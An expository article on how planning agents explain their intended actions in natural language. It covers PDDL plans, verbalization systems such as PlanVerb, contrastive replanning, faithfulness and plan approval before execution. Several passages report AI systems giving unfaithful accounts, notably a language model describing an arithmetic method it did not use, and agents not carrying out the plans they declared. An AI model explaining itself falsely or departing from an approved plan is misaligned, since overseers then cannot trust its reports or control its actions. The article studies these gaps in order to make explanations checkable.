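# Explaining Planning Agents' Intended Actions in Natural Language

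## What is a plan, and what counts as a faithful explanation of it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions to reach a goal. The agent carrying out the actions may be a delivery robot, a game-playing program or a language model operating a web browser. The people around it often want to know beforehand, in ordinary language, what it will do and why. Checking whether such an explanation is true is a separate task from writing it, and its difficulty depends on where in the agent the plan is and on what the explanation claims about the plan.

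### States, actions and costs

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a plan using a written model of the world. In that model, a state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a condition on the final state. Every action also has a cost, such as the minutes it takes.

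In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) represent the effects and costs of actions with one function, δ : A × S → S × ℝ. It takes an action from the set A and a state from the set S, and returns the next state and the cost of the transition. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, and an optimal plan has the lowest cost. A policy is a function that gives the next action for any state, and it need not contain a sequence.

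Most planners read models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL model has a domain file, which defines the types of object, their possible relations and the available actions, and a task file, which gives the concrete objects, the initial state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

Take a small delivery task. A robot and a parcel are in a hall. The parcel must reach the lab, but the lab door is locked and the key is in the office. The robot can hold both objects at once. In PDDL, the action that opens the door could look like this:

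```
(:action unlock-lab
  :precondition (and (robot-in hall) (holding key) (locked lab))
  :effect (and (unlocked lab) (not (locked lab))))
```

The robot's plan has seven steps of one minute each.

| Step | Preconditions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the office | robot in hall | robot in office |
| 2. Take the key | robot and key in office | robot holds key |
| 3. Return to the hall | robot in office | robot in hall |
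| 4. Unlock the lab door | robot in hall, holding key; door locked | door unlocked |
| 5. Take the parcel | robot and parcel in hall | robot holds parcel |
| 6. Enter the lab | robot in hall; door unlocked | robot in lab |
| 7. Put the parcel down | robot in lab, holding parcel | parcel in lab |

The robot could also go round through the loading bay, which needs no key. It would take the parcel, make two moves of six minutes each and put the parcel down, for a total of 14 minutes.

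Step 2 results in the robot holding the key, step 4 requires this, and no step in between undoes it. Planning researchers call this relation a causal link. These links form chains, as when holding the key lets the robot unlock the door, the unlocked door lets it enter the lab, and being in the lab lets it deliver the parcel. Chakraborti and colleagues note that tracing such a chain to the goal is one of the best-known ways to answer "why is this action in the plan?"

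The steps don't all have to happen in the order shown in the table. The robot could pick up the parcel before leaving for the office, or on its return before unlocking the door, and still finish in seven minutes. A partly ordered plan leaves that choice open. So it would be wrong to explain that the robot *had* to unlock the door before picking up the parcel, even if it does so in that order.

The 14-minute detour is also a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues studied satisficing planning, where any valid plan is acceptable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. The validity of a PDDL plan doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But a language model doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid, or that it will find one when one exists, so the researchers used a program called VAL to check every plan against the PDDL files.

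### Where the plan is

A symbolic planner produces the whole plan as data before the robot moves, so a program can turn the steps, and the conditions that connect them, into sentences.

Other agents search over a model learned from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which encodes its observations as a hidden state, a vector of numbers. A learned function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. MuZero uses this function to try out many action sequences (800 simulations per move in board games), picks an action according to how often the search visited it, and searches again at the next time step. The search tree contains something like a plan, but it is a plan over hidden states with "no semantics of environment state"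 attached, so nothing in the design labels one of them "door unlocked".

Searching again at every step also makes the later steps provisional. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that is given a picture of the goal. At each step, it searches for the sequence of movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture in the learned representation. It makes the first movement, observes the result and replans. If the parcel robot worked this way, a seven-step explanation would accurately describe the best route found when the explanation was written, but only the first step would be settled.

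A third kind of agent has no explicit model to search. Its policy is a neural network that maps a situation to an action, and any plan is implicit in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A network can act well without a plan, since it could simply learn to head for the office whenever the lab is locked, without representing any later steps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The researchers argue from probes and interventions that a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban meets all three.

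Finally, a language-model agent can write out its plan before acting. How the plan then affects its actions depends on the surrounding software. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements. In one, a generic loop receives the declared plan as background and chooses each action in response to the last observation. In the other, the declared type of plan determines which program runs the task. The generic loop often failed to preserve the declared structure, a mismatch the paper calls the Plan Declaration–Execution Gap.

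These kinds overlap. A language model may write out a plan and also have a plan that can be read from its activations, and the two may differ.

### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose the parcel robot produces this message: "I will fetch the key, unlock the lab and carry the parcel in. The parcel will be there in seven minutes. I am going this way because the loading bay takes twice as long." The first sentence is a claim about what the robot will do, the second about what it expects to happen as a result, and the third about what caused it to choose this route. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

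The message might say that the robot will pick up the parcel at the start, when in the plan it does so after unlocking the door. This misstates the actions but not the result or the reason. Or the message might add that the lab will be locked again afterwards, although no step in the plan locks it and the planner's model predicts that the door will be open.

Errors about causes are harder to notice. Suppose an engineer wrote a rule that sends the robot through the lab door whenever a key exists, and the planner never computed how long the loading bay route would take. The robot would still take all seven steps and finish on time, as described in the message, but the stated reason would be false. The error would show when conditions changed. If the trip between hall and office took ten minutes each way, the key route would take 25 minutes. A listener who believed the stated reason would expect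 the robot to switch to the loading bay, but the rule would still send it through the lab door.

An explanation should also distinguish expected results from actual ones. If somebody changed the lock last night, the robot's model still predicts delivery in seven minutes. A message reporting that prediction correctly describes what the robot expects, even though the model is wrong about the building. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, trace such problems to the gap between deciding and executing, when events outside the agent's model can intervene or the agent can change its plan.

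Some agents may have no expectation to report. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent without a model of the world cannot predict what its actions will change, though it may still intend outcomes. The Sokoban result is evidence against the first claim as a general rule, because Bush and colleagues found predictions of future box movements inside such an agent. But they studied one network in one puzzle, so a statement like "it expects the parcel to arrive" needs separate evidence for any other policy.

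Not every expected result is a reason for acting, either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for this. In its first version, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. The robot's plan leaves the office without its key. If the detour were guaranteed to do the same, it would still be worse because it takes 14 minutes, so the missing key is a side effect. But if the parcel were guaranteed to reach the lab even when the robot stayed where it is, staying would be at least as good as going, so the robot intended the delivery.

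Baier and colleagues point out a limit of feature attribution for claims about causes. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input influenced an output. Applied to a policy network, they might show that the image of the locked door strongly influenced the choice to go to the office, but they would not show how going there helps to deliver the parcel.

The sentence "I will take the key" can be a prediction or an expression of intention. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew this distinction in her book *Intention*, and *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives her example, "I am going to fail this exam". Thompson's *Intention* (1998) retells her comparison of a shopper's list with the list kept by a detective who follows the shopper. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. Sentences generated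 from a finished plan are like the detective's list, because the text should be corrected if it doesn't match the plan. A language-model agent's declared plan is supposed to work like the shopper's list, but in the generic loop that Oota and colleagues tested, nothing makes the agent go back and do the planned steps it skipped.

### Faithful, plausible and checkable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper deals with systems that make single predictions about text, so its definition of faithfulness concerns causes. An agent that has yet to act needs a slightly wider definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what it is meant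 to describe, whether that is the coming actions, the predicted results or the source of the choice. The robot with the engineer's rule gave a message that was faithful about its actions but unfaithful about its reason.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case in which a model gave a plausible but false explanation of how it reached a correct answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path inside the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

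Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, as when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. They consider better decisions by users weak evidence of faithfulness too. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it but learn nothing from the highlights about how it reached its answers. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect that none will be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness measured by degree.

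*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by prediction. An observer who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions than one who has not. The test is easy to apply and suits claims about actions. It is weaker on causes, because the result depends on which similar cases the observer has to predict. For example, if a robot uses the lab door because of a rule, the explanation "It takes the faster route" would still predict its choice perfectly in every building where the lab door happens to be faster. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

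An explanation is checkable if a stated procedure can test its claims without relying on the explainer's word. Checkability is separate from faithfulness, since a checkable claim may be false and a faithful one may be impossible to confirm. Much is checkable with a symbolic plan. VAL can test whether the seven steps reach the goal, and a search can test whether a lower-cost plan exists. Both tests are relative to the written model, so neither would detect the changed lock. For a neural network, the usual procedure is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, a text or an activation to see whether behaviour shifts as the explanation predicts.

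### Why the report should come first

People who hear a plan before the agent acts can still refuse or correct it. For example, somebody in the hall may know that a colleague needs the key in five minutes, a fact missing from the robot's model. In *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that help run particle accelerators, the agent generates a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine.

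Approving a plan is useful only if the agent then takes the approved steps. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a person and an agent agree on a plan before the agent starts. The plan on the screen differs from the agent's internal representation, so the software has to translate each edit into a form the agent can use. If that translation fails, the person's edit changes the displayed text but not the agent's plan.

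## How is a symbolic plan turned into sentences?

A symbolic planner returns a list of actions with their arguments, often with the ordering constraints and causal links between them. Verbalization turns this data into natural-language text. The program has to choose which parts of the plan to mention and then how to word them, and either choice can make the text misleading even when the plan is sound.

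### Instructions for a car that won't start

Mellish and Evans (1989), in *Natural Language Generation from Plans*, describe a program that writes instructions from the output of NONLIN, a planner from 1976. NONLIN starts with an abstract action and expands it into smaller ones until it reaches steps a person can carry out directly. It returns this hierarchy with the steps' order and preconditions.

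In the demonstration, a fault-finding program asks a driver whether there is a spark at the car's distributor. The driver can type "how" to ask how to check. NONLIN then makes a six-step plan in which the driver takes the dirt cover off the engine, disconnects the coil lead from the distributor cap, gets into the cab, starts the engine, returns to the front of the car and checks the coil lead for a spark. The text generator works on this plan in four stages.

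*Message planning* decides what to express and in roughly what order. Its output is a formal expression that contains no English. Much of the content here concerns the order of the steps. The general recipe for testing the spark doesn't specify whether the driver starts the engine before or after going to the front of the car. NONLIN had to order these actions because the driver can't be in two places at once, so the message planner adds a justification with three parts. A `hypo_result` expression records that if the driver went to the front now, the driver would not be in the cab. A `prereqs` expression records that starting the engine requires being in the cab, and a `neccbefore` expression gives the conclusion that the engine must be started first. The system can also justify an order with a causal link.

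*Message simplification* tidies the expression with rewrite rules. The message planner inserts wait instructions by default, in case another part of the plan causes a delay, and one set of rules deletes those with nothing to wait for. Other rules replace "the mechanic" with a reference to the reader, and turn "achieve the state of being at the front of the car" into "go to the front of the car".

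*Structure building* matches each pattern in the message to a grammatical structure. For `hypo_result`, the rule builds a present-tense "if" clause containing "now", followed by a clause containing "will" and "afterwards". A small dictionary supplies a verb for each action and a noun phrase for each object.

*Linearization* orders the words, for example by placing a verb before its complements and the complements before adverbs. The finished justification ends with "Therefore before going to the front of the car you must start the engine."

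### What the plans lacked

The car text is stiff but understandable. A recipe for paprika potatoes reads better, though Mellish and Evans wrote its plan by hand to imitate a planner's output. A text about installing the services in a new house is repetitive and hard to follow, and Mellish and Evans traced many of its faults to the plan.

A builder installs the drains before the rough plumbing, presumably because the pipes are hard to line up otherwise. But the person who wrote the house-building model encoded the order directly, so each action's only precondition was that certain earlier actions were complete. A planner can work from that model, but a text generator can't explain the order because the model doesn't include the reason for it. A model of the parcel robot's task could have the same problem. If the only precondition of unlocking the door were "step 3 is finished", the planner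 could still produce the seven correct steps, but no program could learn from them that the robot needs the key to open the door.

The hierarchy was less useful than Mellish and Evans had hoped. Because NONLIN represented gaining access to the distributor as an abstract action, the generator gave it its own titled section, although it consisted only of detaching the dirt cover. But installing the services of a house became one long section that needed breaking up. The levels in a planner's hierarchy help it generate plans efficiently, but people don't necessarily group the actions that way.

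The generator also inaccurately joined unordered actions with "meanwhile", as in an instruction to install the drains and meanwhile install the rough wiring. This reads more naturally than "in any order", but it suggests that the actions should happen at the same time. NONLIN cannot represent that because it treats every basic action as instantaneous. Mellish and Evans warn that hiding the planner's limited view of the world could be very dangerous where correct execution is critical.

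They also left out the warnings that people include in good instructions. A planner may spend a long time on possibilities that fail, but the finished plan contains only the actions that work. Mellish and Evans therefore suggest generating text from a record of the planner's search.

A good description can also leave out parts of the plan. Young (1999), in *Cooperative Plan Identification*, built a system that generates candidate descriptions of a plan and tests them to find a concise one that readers can still follow. People following its instructions made fewer errors and achieved more of their goals than people following instructions produced by other methods. However, these readers were carrying out the plan themselves. Someone who has to approve a robot's plan may need details that a person following instructions could fill in.

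### Letting the listener choose the detail

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, let the listener decide how much to hear. Their robot carries objects and accompanies visitors through three connected university buildings, and it can describe its route under three settings:

- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. The four levels run from map coordinates, through distances and turning angles, then plain left and right turns, to landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
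- **Locality** selects the whole route, one region of it, or the area around a single landmark.
- **Specificity** ranges from a general picture, through one phrase per floor, to a description of every segment.

The program labels the points of the route with landmarks and cuts the route to the part the listener cares about. It then divides that part into segments, fills in a hand-written sentence template for each segment and joins the results with "then". For a trip from the third floor to the seventh, a detailed narrative in landmarks has seven clauses, which mention the elevator, a bridge and a kitchen, among other things. A visitor who only wants to know how far the robot went on the seventh floor gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

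The researchers generated text for 24 routes using all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, and general pictures averaged between 10 and 18, so the settings change text length as intended. The researchers did not test whether listeners understood the text.

Rosenthal and colleagues use the same method to describe a route the robot is about to take and one it has completed. The plan is enough to support "I will take the elevator", but "I took the elevator" is true only if the robot did so. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021), an underwater inspection robot reports each stage separately. The program uses a template to announce that the robot has started moving between two points and how long this should take. It reports the robot's arrival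 only once the control software has confirmed it. If an action fails, the text gives the error and the new set of actions.

### PlanVerb: reasons from causal links

The route descriptions give no reasons. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) added reasons and extended the method from routes to any kind of plan written in PDDL. It also accepts many plans in RDDL, a language for planning under uncertainty.

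PlanVerb needs an engineer to tag each action and each predicate (the pattern for a fact, such as "object in room") with a verb and its grammatical companions. For the parcel robot's moves, the tags could look like this:

```
; verb = go / travel
; subject = ?r
; prep = from the ?from
; prep = to the ?to !
(:action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - room) ... )
```

A slash separates synonyms, and PlanVerb picks one at random. An exclamation mark shows that even the shortest version must keep the phrase. To build a sentence, PlanVerb replaces the variables with objects from the plan and conjugates the verb in the future, present or past tense, depending on how far the robot has got. It uses the tags on predicates to describe goals, such as "the parcel being at the lab".

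To find the reasons for actions, PlanVerb represents the plan as a graph and traces the causal links backwards from each action that achieves a goal. In the parcel plan, the trace starts at putting the parcel down (step 7), goes back to taking the parcel (step 5) and entering the lab (step 6), and ends at the trip to the office (step 1).

The program then divides the causal links by how close together the steps are. Action aⱼ is an *immediate justification* of an earlier action aᵢ if every action from aᵢ up to the one just before aⱼ has a causal link to aⱼ. Taking the parcel, entering the lab and putting the parcel down are consecutive steps, and the first two both support the third, so step 7, putting the parcel down, is an immediate justification of both. A *deferred justification* is a link that skips over an action that doesn't support the later step. Unlocking the door makes it possible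 to enter the lab, but the robot picks up the parcel in between, which doesn't help it get through the door.

The user chooses one of five explanation levels.

| Level | What it adds | Effect on the parcel text |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | No reasons, only the steps in order | Seven separate sentences |
| E2 | Immediate justifications | "…so I can unlock the lab door" |
| E3 | Deferred justifications, if the action achieves a goal | Nothing new |
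| E4 | The goals that actions achieve | "…to achieve the goal of the parcel being at the lab" |
| E5 | All remaining deferred justifications | "…unlock the lab door so I can later enter the lab" |

PlanVerb adapts the three earlier settings to plans. At abstraction level A2 it gives the duration of each action, at A3 it leaves durations out, and at A4 it also drops every phrase that grammar or the tags don't require. Locality can restrict the text to a range of steps or to one object, such as a key. Specificity determines whether the text is a detailed narrative, a summary, or a general picture limited to the actions that achieve goals.

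The following texts apply these rules by hand to the parcel plan. A run of the program could use other synonyms and linking phrases. With a detailed narrative at A3 and E1, the robot gives only the steps:

> I will go from the hall to the office. I will take the key at the office. I will go from the office to the hall. I will unlock the lab door. I will take the parcel at the hall. I will enter the lab. I will put down the parcel at the lab.

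With a summary at A3 and E4, it also gives reasons:

> I will go from the hall to the office, take the key at the office and go from the office to the hall so I can unlock the lab door. I will take the parcel at the hall and enter the lab so I can put down the parcel at the lab, to achieve the goal of the parcel being at the lab.

The longer sentences explain why the robot fetches the key, but not why it unlocks the door. Level E4 omits the link between unlocking the door and entering the lab because the link is deferred and neither action achieves the goal by itself. Most readers will guess the connection here, but they might not in an unfamiliar domain. The omission also depends on an arbitrary choice by the planner. If the robot took the parcel before unlocking the door, the link would be immediate and the E4 text would include it, although both orders take seven minutes.

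The summary setting also compresses repeated actions. When an action is repeated with only one object changed, PlanVerb merges the objects into a list, so grasping A, then B, then C becomes "grasp A, B and C". When one move ends where the next begins, PlanVerb joins them and keeps the middle point as a "via". If a plan involves several robots, it first separates their actions, because one robot's consecutive steps may be interleaved with another's.

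Nothing in the seven-step plan meets these conditions. The two moves in the 14-minute detour would become "I will go from the hall to the lab (via the loading bay)". At A4, the part in brackets also disappears. The remaining sentence is true, but somebody waiting beside the locked lab door could think the robot will come through that door.

A user can also ask about a single action, as in "Why did you grasp the paper?" PlanVerb matches the question to a step in the plan and prompts the user to choose if several steps fit. Its answer lists everything the step makes possible later and any goals it achieves.

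### What 42 readers understood

Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two texts about the same plan, in which two robots do errands in an office. One text used the settings of the shorter-sentence example above (A3, detailed narrative, E1), and the other used those of the second example (A3, summary, E4). They counterbalanced the order of the texts, and it made no significant difference. More than half of the participants were unfamiliar with task planning, and only four were experts.

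The participants answered multiple-choice questions about why particular actions were in the plan. More than 80% answered correctly after reading the justified summary, compared with about half after reading the plain list. Even on the easiest question, only 61.9% of those who read the list were correct. Between 20% and 40% of participants said they didn't know the answer to a given question after reading the list, compared with at most one person after reading the summary. Participants rated their confidence at 5.67 out of 7 on average with the summary and 4.11 with the list. They rated the grammar of the two texts almost equally.

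The experiment can't separate the effects of justification and compression because the texts differed in both. The justifications probably accounted for most of the difference in results, since the questions asked for reasons and only the summary stated any. But the summary was also more compact and organized its description of the robots' errands differently, which may have made the answers easier to find. Testing a detailed narrative with justifications and a summary without them would have separated these effects.

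The survey also measured how well people could recover the reasons PlanVerb gave. If PlanVerb had linked an action to the wrong purpose, a careful reader would have learned that purpose.

### When "so I can" is the wrong phrase

Such errors can occur even if every causal link is correct. *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (Lindner and Olz, 2022) describes a robot that has to serve a coke and keep the fridge stocked. The fridge has room for only one can. Serving the coke empties the fridge, and the fridge must be empty before the robot can refill it, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. A text in the style of PlanVerb would therefore state that the robot serves the coke to later refill the fridge, when the refilling actually repairs a side effect of the serving.

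The parcel plan contains a similar causal link. Going to the office puts the robot in the office, which is a precondition for leaving it. At level E5, PlanVerb's rules call for a text like "I will go from the hall to the office so I can later go from the office to the hall." The causal link exists, but leaving the office is not the purpose of the trip.

Lindner and Olz use a counterfactual test to separate facts that make an action necessary from facts that make it possible. A fact makes an action necessary if, when the fact is instead assumed false just before the action, some or all of the later steps would reach the goal without that action. For example, the parcel robot is not in the hall after it takes the key. If it were, steps 4 to 7 would be enough to deliver the parcel, so being away from the hall makes the return trip necessary. The explanation can then include that the robot has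 to go back because going to the office takes it out of the hall.

The test also finds reasons that causal links miss. For example, a robot might plan to apologize after passing too close to a person. Apologizing has no preconditions, so no causal link connects it to the close pass, but the apology would be unnecessary if the robot had kept its distance.

This improvement takes more computing time. Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact makes an action necessary is NP-complete, and they expect the time to grow exponentially with plan length. For a three-step plan on a real robot, the explanations took 120 milliseconds. Their method doesn't solve the problem of shortening a chain of links. For example, serving the coke allows the refilling, and the refilling puts coke in the fridge, but it would be absurd to say that serving the coke puts coke in the fridge.

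### What templates guarantee

If the tags are right, a program that writes one phrase per step cannot mention an action that isn't in the plan. PDDL treats the tags as comments, so planners ignore them. If an engineer gave `unlock-lab` the verb "lock", the plans would still be valid, but every description of that action would be wrong. Somebody therefore has to check the tags, but only once per action rather than once per plan.

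Templates also limit style. Mellish and Evans found that repeated sentence patterns made their texts dull and sometimes ambiguous, and Canal and colleagues list pronouns and plurals among the features PlanVerb still lacks. Language models write more fluently, and *I Can Tell What I am Doing* presents RONAR, a system that uses one to narrate a robot's experiences. However, a language model isn't guaranteed to mention only actions that are in the plan.

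Templates can produce the parcel robot's statement that it will fetch the key and carry the parcel in, and they can support its claim about the seven minutes by stating how long each step takes. They cannot produce its reason for avoiding the loading bay, because that reason appears nowhere in the seven steps, and better wording would not supply it. Canal and colleagues report that PlanVerb users also wanted reasons that go beyond how one step leads to another. To give such a reason truthfully, a program needs information about the alternative plan that the robot did not choose.

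## How can an agent explain why it chose this plan over another?

In its message, the parcel robot says it is avoiding the loading bay because that route takes twice as long. A program needs a plan that uses the loading bay to support this claim, but a planner normally returns only the plan it chose. One remedy is to have the planner work out the alternative when somebody asks about it.

### Planning again with the listener's alternative

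People who ask "why?" about a plan usually have an alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When somebody asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber. To avoid this kind of misunderstanding, the researchers treat each question about a plan as a contrastive question, "why A rather than B?" B is called the foil. Their program answers in five steps:

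1. The user picks an action in the plan and a type of question.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint φ, a condition that the current plan doesn't meet.
3. It adds φ to the planning model Π. The result is a hypothetical model, written Π × φ, and every plan for this model is also a plan for Π that meets φ.
4. The same planner solves the hypothetical model, and VAL checks the new plan against the original model.
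5. The screen shows both plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.

The user can then question the new plan too, which adds a second constraint to the first.

Suppose somebody asks the parcel robot, "Why take the key?" The foil is a plan in which the robot doesn't take it. Krarup and colleagues ban an action by adding one fact to the model, which for the key could look like this:

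```
(:action take-key
  :precondition (and (robot-in office) (key-in office))
  :effect (and (holding key) (not (key-in office))
               (not (not-done-take-key))))

(:init ... (not-done-take-key))
(:goal (and (parcel-in lab) (not-done-take-key)))
```

The fact `not-done-take-key` is true at the start, and the goal now requires it to be true at the end. Taking the key deletes this fact and no action restores it, so a plan that includes taking the key can't reach the goal. The constraint is ordinary PDDL, so the planner needs no changes.

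When the key is banned, the planner returns the detour through the loading bay. This plan drops five steps from the original, adds two, and takes 14 minutes instead of 7. A template can turn this comparison into "I am taking the key because the delivery would take 14 minutes without it, instead of 7."

This sentence compares two plans but doesn't describe how the planner found either of them. Krarup and colleagues accept that limit because their method treats the planner as a black box. The limit matters for the robot with the engineer's rule, which uses the lab door whenever a key exists. Replanning would produce the same sentence for that robot, with both times correct, even though the comparison played no part in its choice. The answer is therefore good evidence that the plan is better than the alternative, but weaker evidence of why the robot chose it.

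### Seven types of question

To find out what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. They sorted 151 of the questions into seven contrastive types and wrote a constraint for each type. The parcel examples below are not from the study.

| Question | Parcel example | Constraint on the new plan | Times asked |
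|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A not in the plan? | Why not go from the hall to the loading bay? | It must include A | 17 |
| Why is A in the plan? | Why take the key? | It must not include A | 75 |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | Why go to the office first, rather than take the parcel? | It must do B at this point | 35 |
| Why do A before B, or after it? | Why unlock the door before taking the parcel? | It must respect the opposite order | 10 |
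| Why do A outside a time window? | Why not unlock the door only in the first two minutes? | It may do A only inside the window | 6 |
| Why not do A within a time window? | Why not take the parcel in the first minute? | It must do A inside the window, and may repeat it elsewhere | 2 |
| Why do A at this time, rather than a given amount earlier or later? | Why not take the parcel at least three minutes earlier? | It must do A in the earlier or later period | 6 |

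Sometimes the new plan shows that the robot had no particular reason for its choice. The robot unlocks the door before taking the parcel, but the planner can swap the two steps and still deliver in seven minutes. If somebody asks why the robot chose that order, it should say that either order would work.

For the third type, unlike the others, the program keeps the plan up to the questioned action, carries out B instead and plans again from the resulting state. Krarup and colleagues demonstrate this in a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on shelves. A user asks why Tom prepares a shelf instead of picking up the pallet beside it. If Tom picked up the pallet, both robots would be carrying one and no shelf would be ready. A robot can't prepare a shelf while it is carrying a pallet, so neither could ever unload.

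Users may have to work out the reason by comparing the two plans. In the original warehouse plan, Tom makes a seemingly pointless move to another shelf after preparing all the shelves that the robots need. Banning the move lengthens the plan from 20.003 to 23.502 minutes. Without the move, Tom would be standing at the shelf where Jerry has to unload, so Tom has to deliver that pallet himself. The screen shows the longer plan, but its text doesn't mention the blocked shelf.

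### What the user study tested

Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to explore the warehouse plan until they were satisfied with their understanding. All of them could ask the same questions. Ten saw the new plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted, while the other ten saw the new plan next to the old one without these aids. The group with the aids asked 5.1 questions on average, and the group without them asked 3.7. On a questionnaire about how satisfying the explanations were, the median answer was "somewhat agree" in the group with the aids and "neutral" in the other.

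Both groups received replanned alternatives, so the study measured the value of the highlighting, not of replanning. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. The reported p-value of about one in ten million is too small for the test result if there were only 20 independent observations, so the researchers probably treated each person's several answers as independent. The written comments point to the same gap as the warehouse example. One participant wanted to see the logic behind the choice of an action, and another wanted the explanation "in the format of a sentence".

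### When the new plan is a poor answer

A plan can meet the constraint a user sets without answering the user's question. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes a delivery problem with two packages and two trucks. The user wonders why one truck couldn't carry both packages, so asks for package 1 to go on truck 1. The planner does this but moves package 2 to truck 2, so the new plan still uses both trucks.

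Replanning from the moment of the user's action produces a plan with one truck, but it keeps everything the original plan did before that moment. In a second version of the problem, one driver starts far away and still walks 60 time units to reach the trucks, although the other driver could make both deliveries alone. Borgo and colleagues solve this case by planning the parts before and after the user's action separately.

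An action the user asks for can also appear in the plan without doing anything useful. Suppose somebody asks the parcel robot why it doesn't go from the hall to the loading bay. The planner could deliver the parcel through the lab door as before, then send the robot back to the hall and on to the loading bay for no reason. If leaving the lab takes one minute, this plan takes 14 minutes, the same as the real detour, so even an optimal planner could return it. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stronger constraint that requires the action to contribute to a goal through a chain of causal links. In the warehouse, the planner met this constraint by having Tom put a pallet on the shelf in question and immediately pick it up again.

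The comparison also depends on how good the planner is. A constraint only removes plans, so the best plan for Π × φ can't be better than the best plan for Π. If the planner is optimal, comparing the two plans shows exactly how much worse the user's alternative is, which is seven minutes in the parcel case. Many planners stop once they find a plan that is good enough. With the key banned, such a planner might send the robot to the office and back before it takes the detour. The robot would then report that the delivery takes 16 minutes without the key, which overstates the advantage of its own plan.

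The error can also go the other way. If the planner had first returned the detour and a user asked why the robot was using the loading bay, the ban would lead to the seven-minute plan. Krarup and colleagues saw this happen with randomly generated questions. In one problem about stacking crates, adding a constraint shortened the best plan the planner could find from about 256 time units to 171. They see this as a benefit, because users can improve plans by questioning them. But it also means the original plan had no good justification, and the program should report that.

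Sometimes the planner finds no plan. In the same experiments, it failed on 86 of 840 constrained problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the original problems. Thirty of these failures came from the 120 attempts to ban an action, the constraint used to answer "why is A in the plan?", which was by far the most common question in the survey. In two small problems about scheduling a space station crew, the planner failed on all 20 bans. The banned actions may have been indispensable, but the planner did not prove this. An explanation should therefore say that the planner found no other plan in the time allowed, not that no other plan exists.

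When the planner found a plan, the median extra waiting time was under four seconds for every problem. Of the 30 problems, 20 were still solvable after 12 random constraints were added one after another.

If no alternative plan exists, the user may still want to know why. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) uses landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. An unsolvable problem has no valid plans to extract landmarks from, so the method takes them from a more abstract version that has a solution, and uses them as subgoals. If the building had no loading bay, the landmarks of the parcel task would include the robot holding the key and the door being unlocked. With the key banned, the robot could not achieve the first landmark. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to planning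 with continuous change. It looks for regions that every successful run must cross, such as a doorway, and explains the failure by identifying one that the agent cannot reach.

### When the listener has a different model

All of this assumes the listener has roughly the right picture of the task. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues distinguishes two causes of confusion about a plan. The listener may have the same model as the planner but be less able to search through it, or may have a different model.

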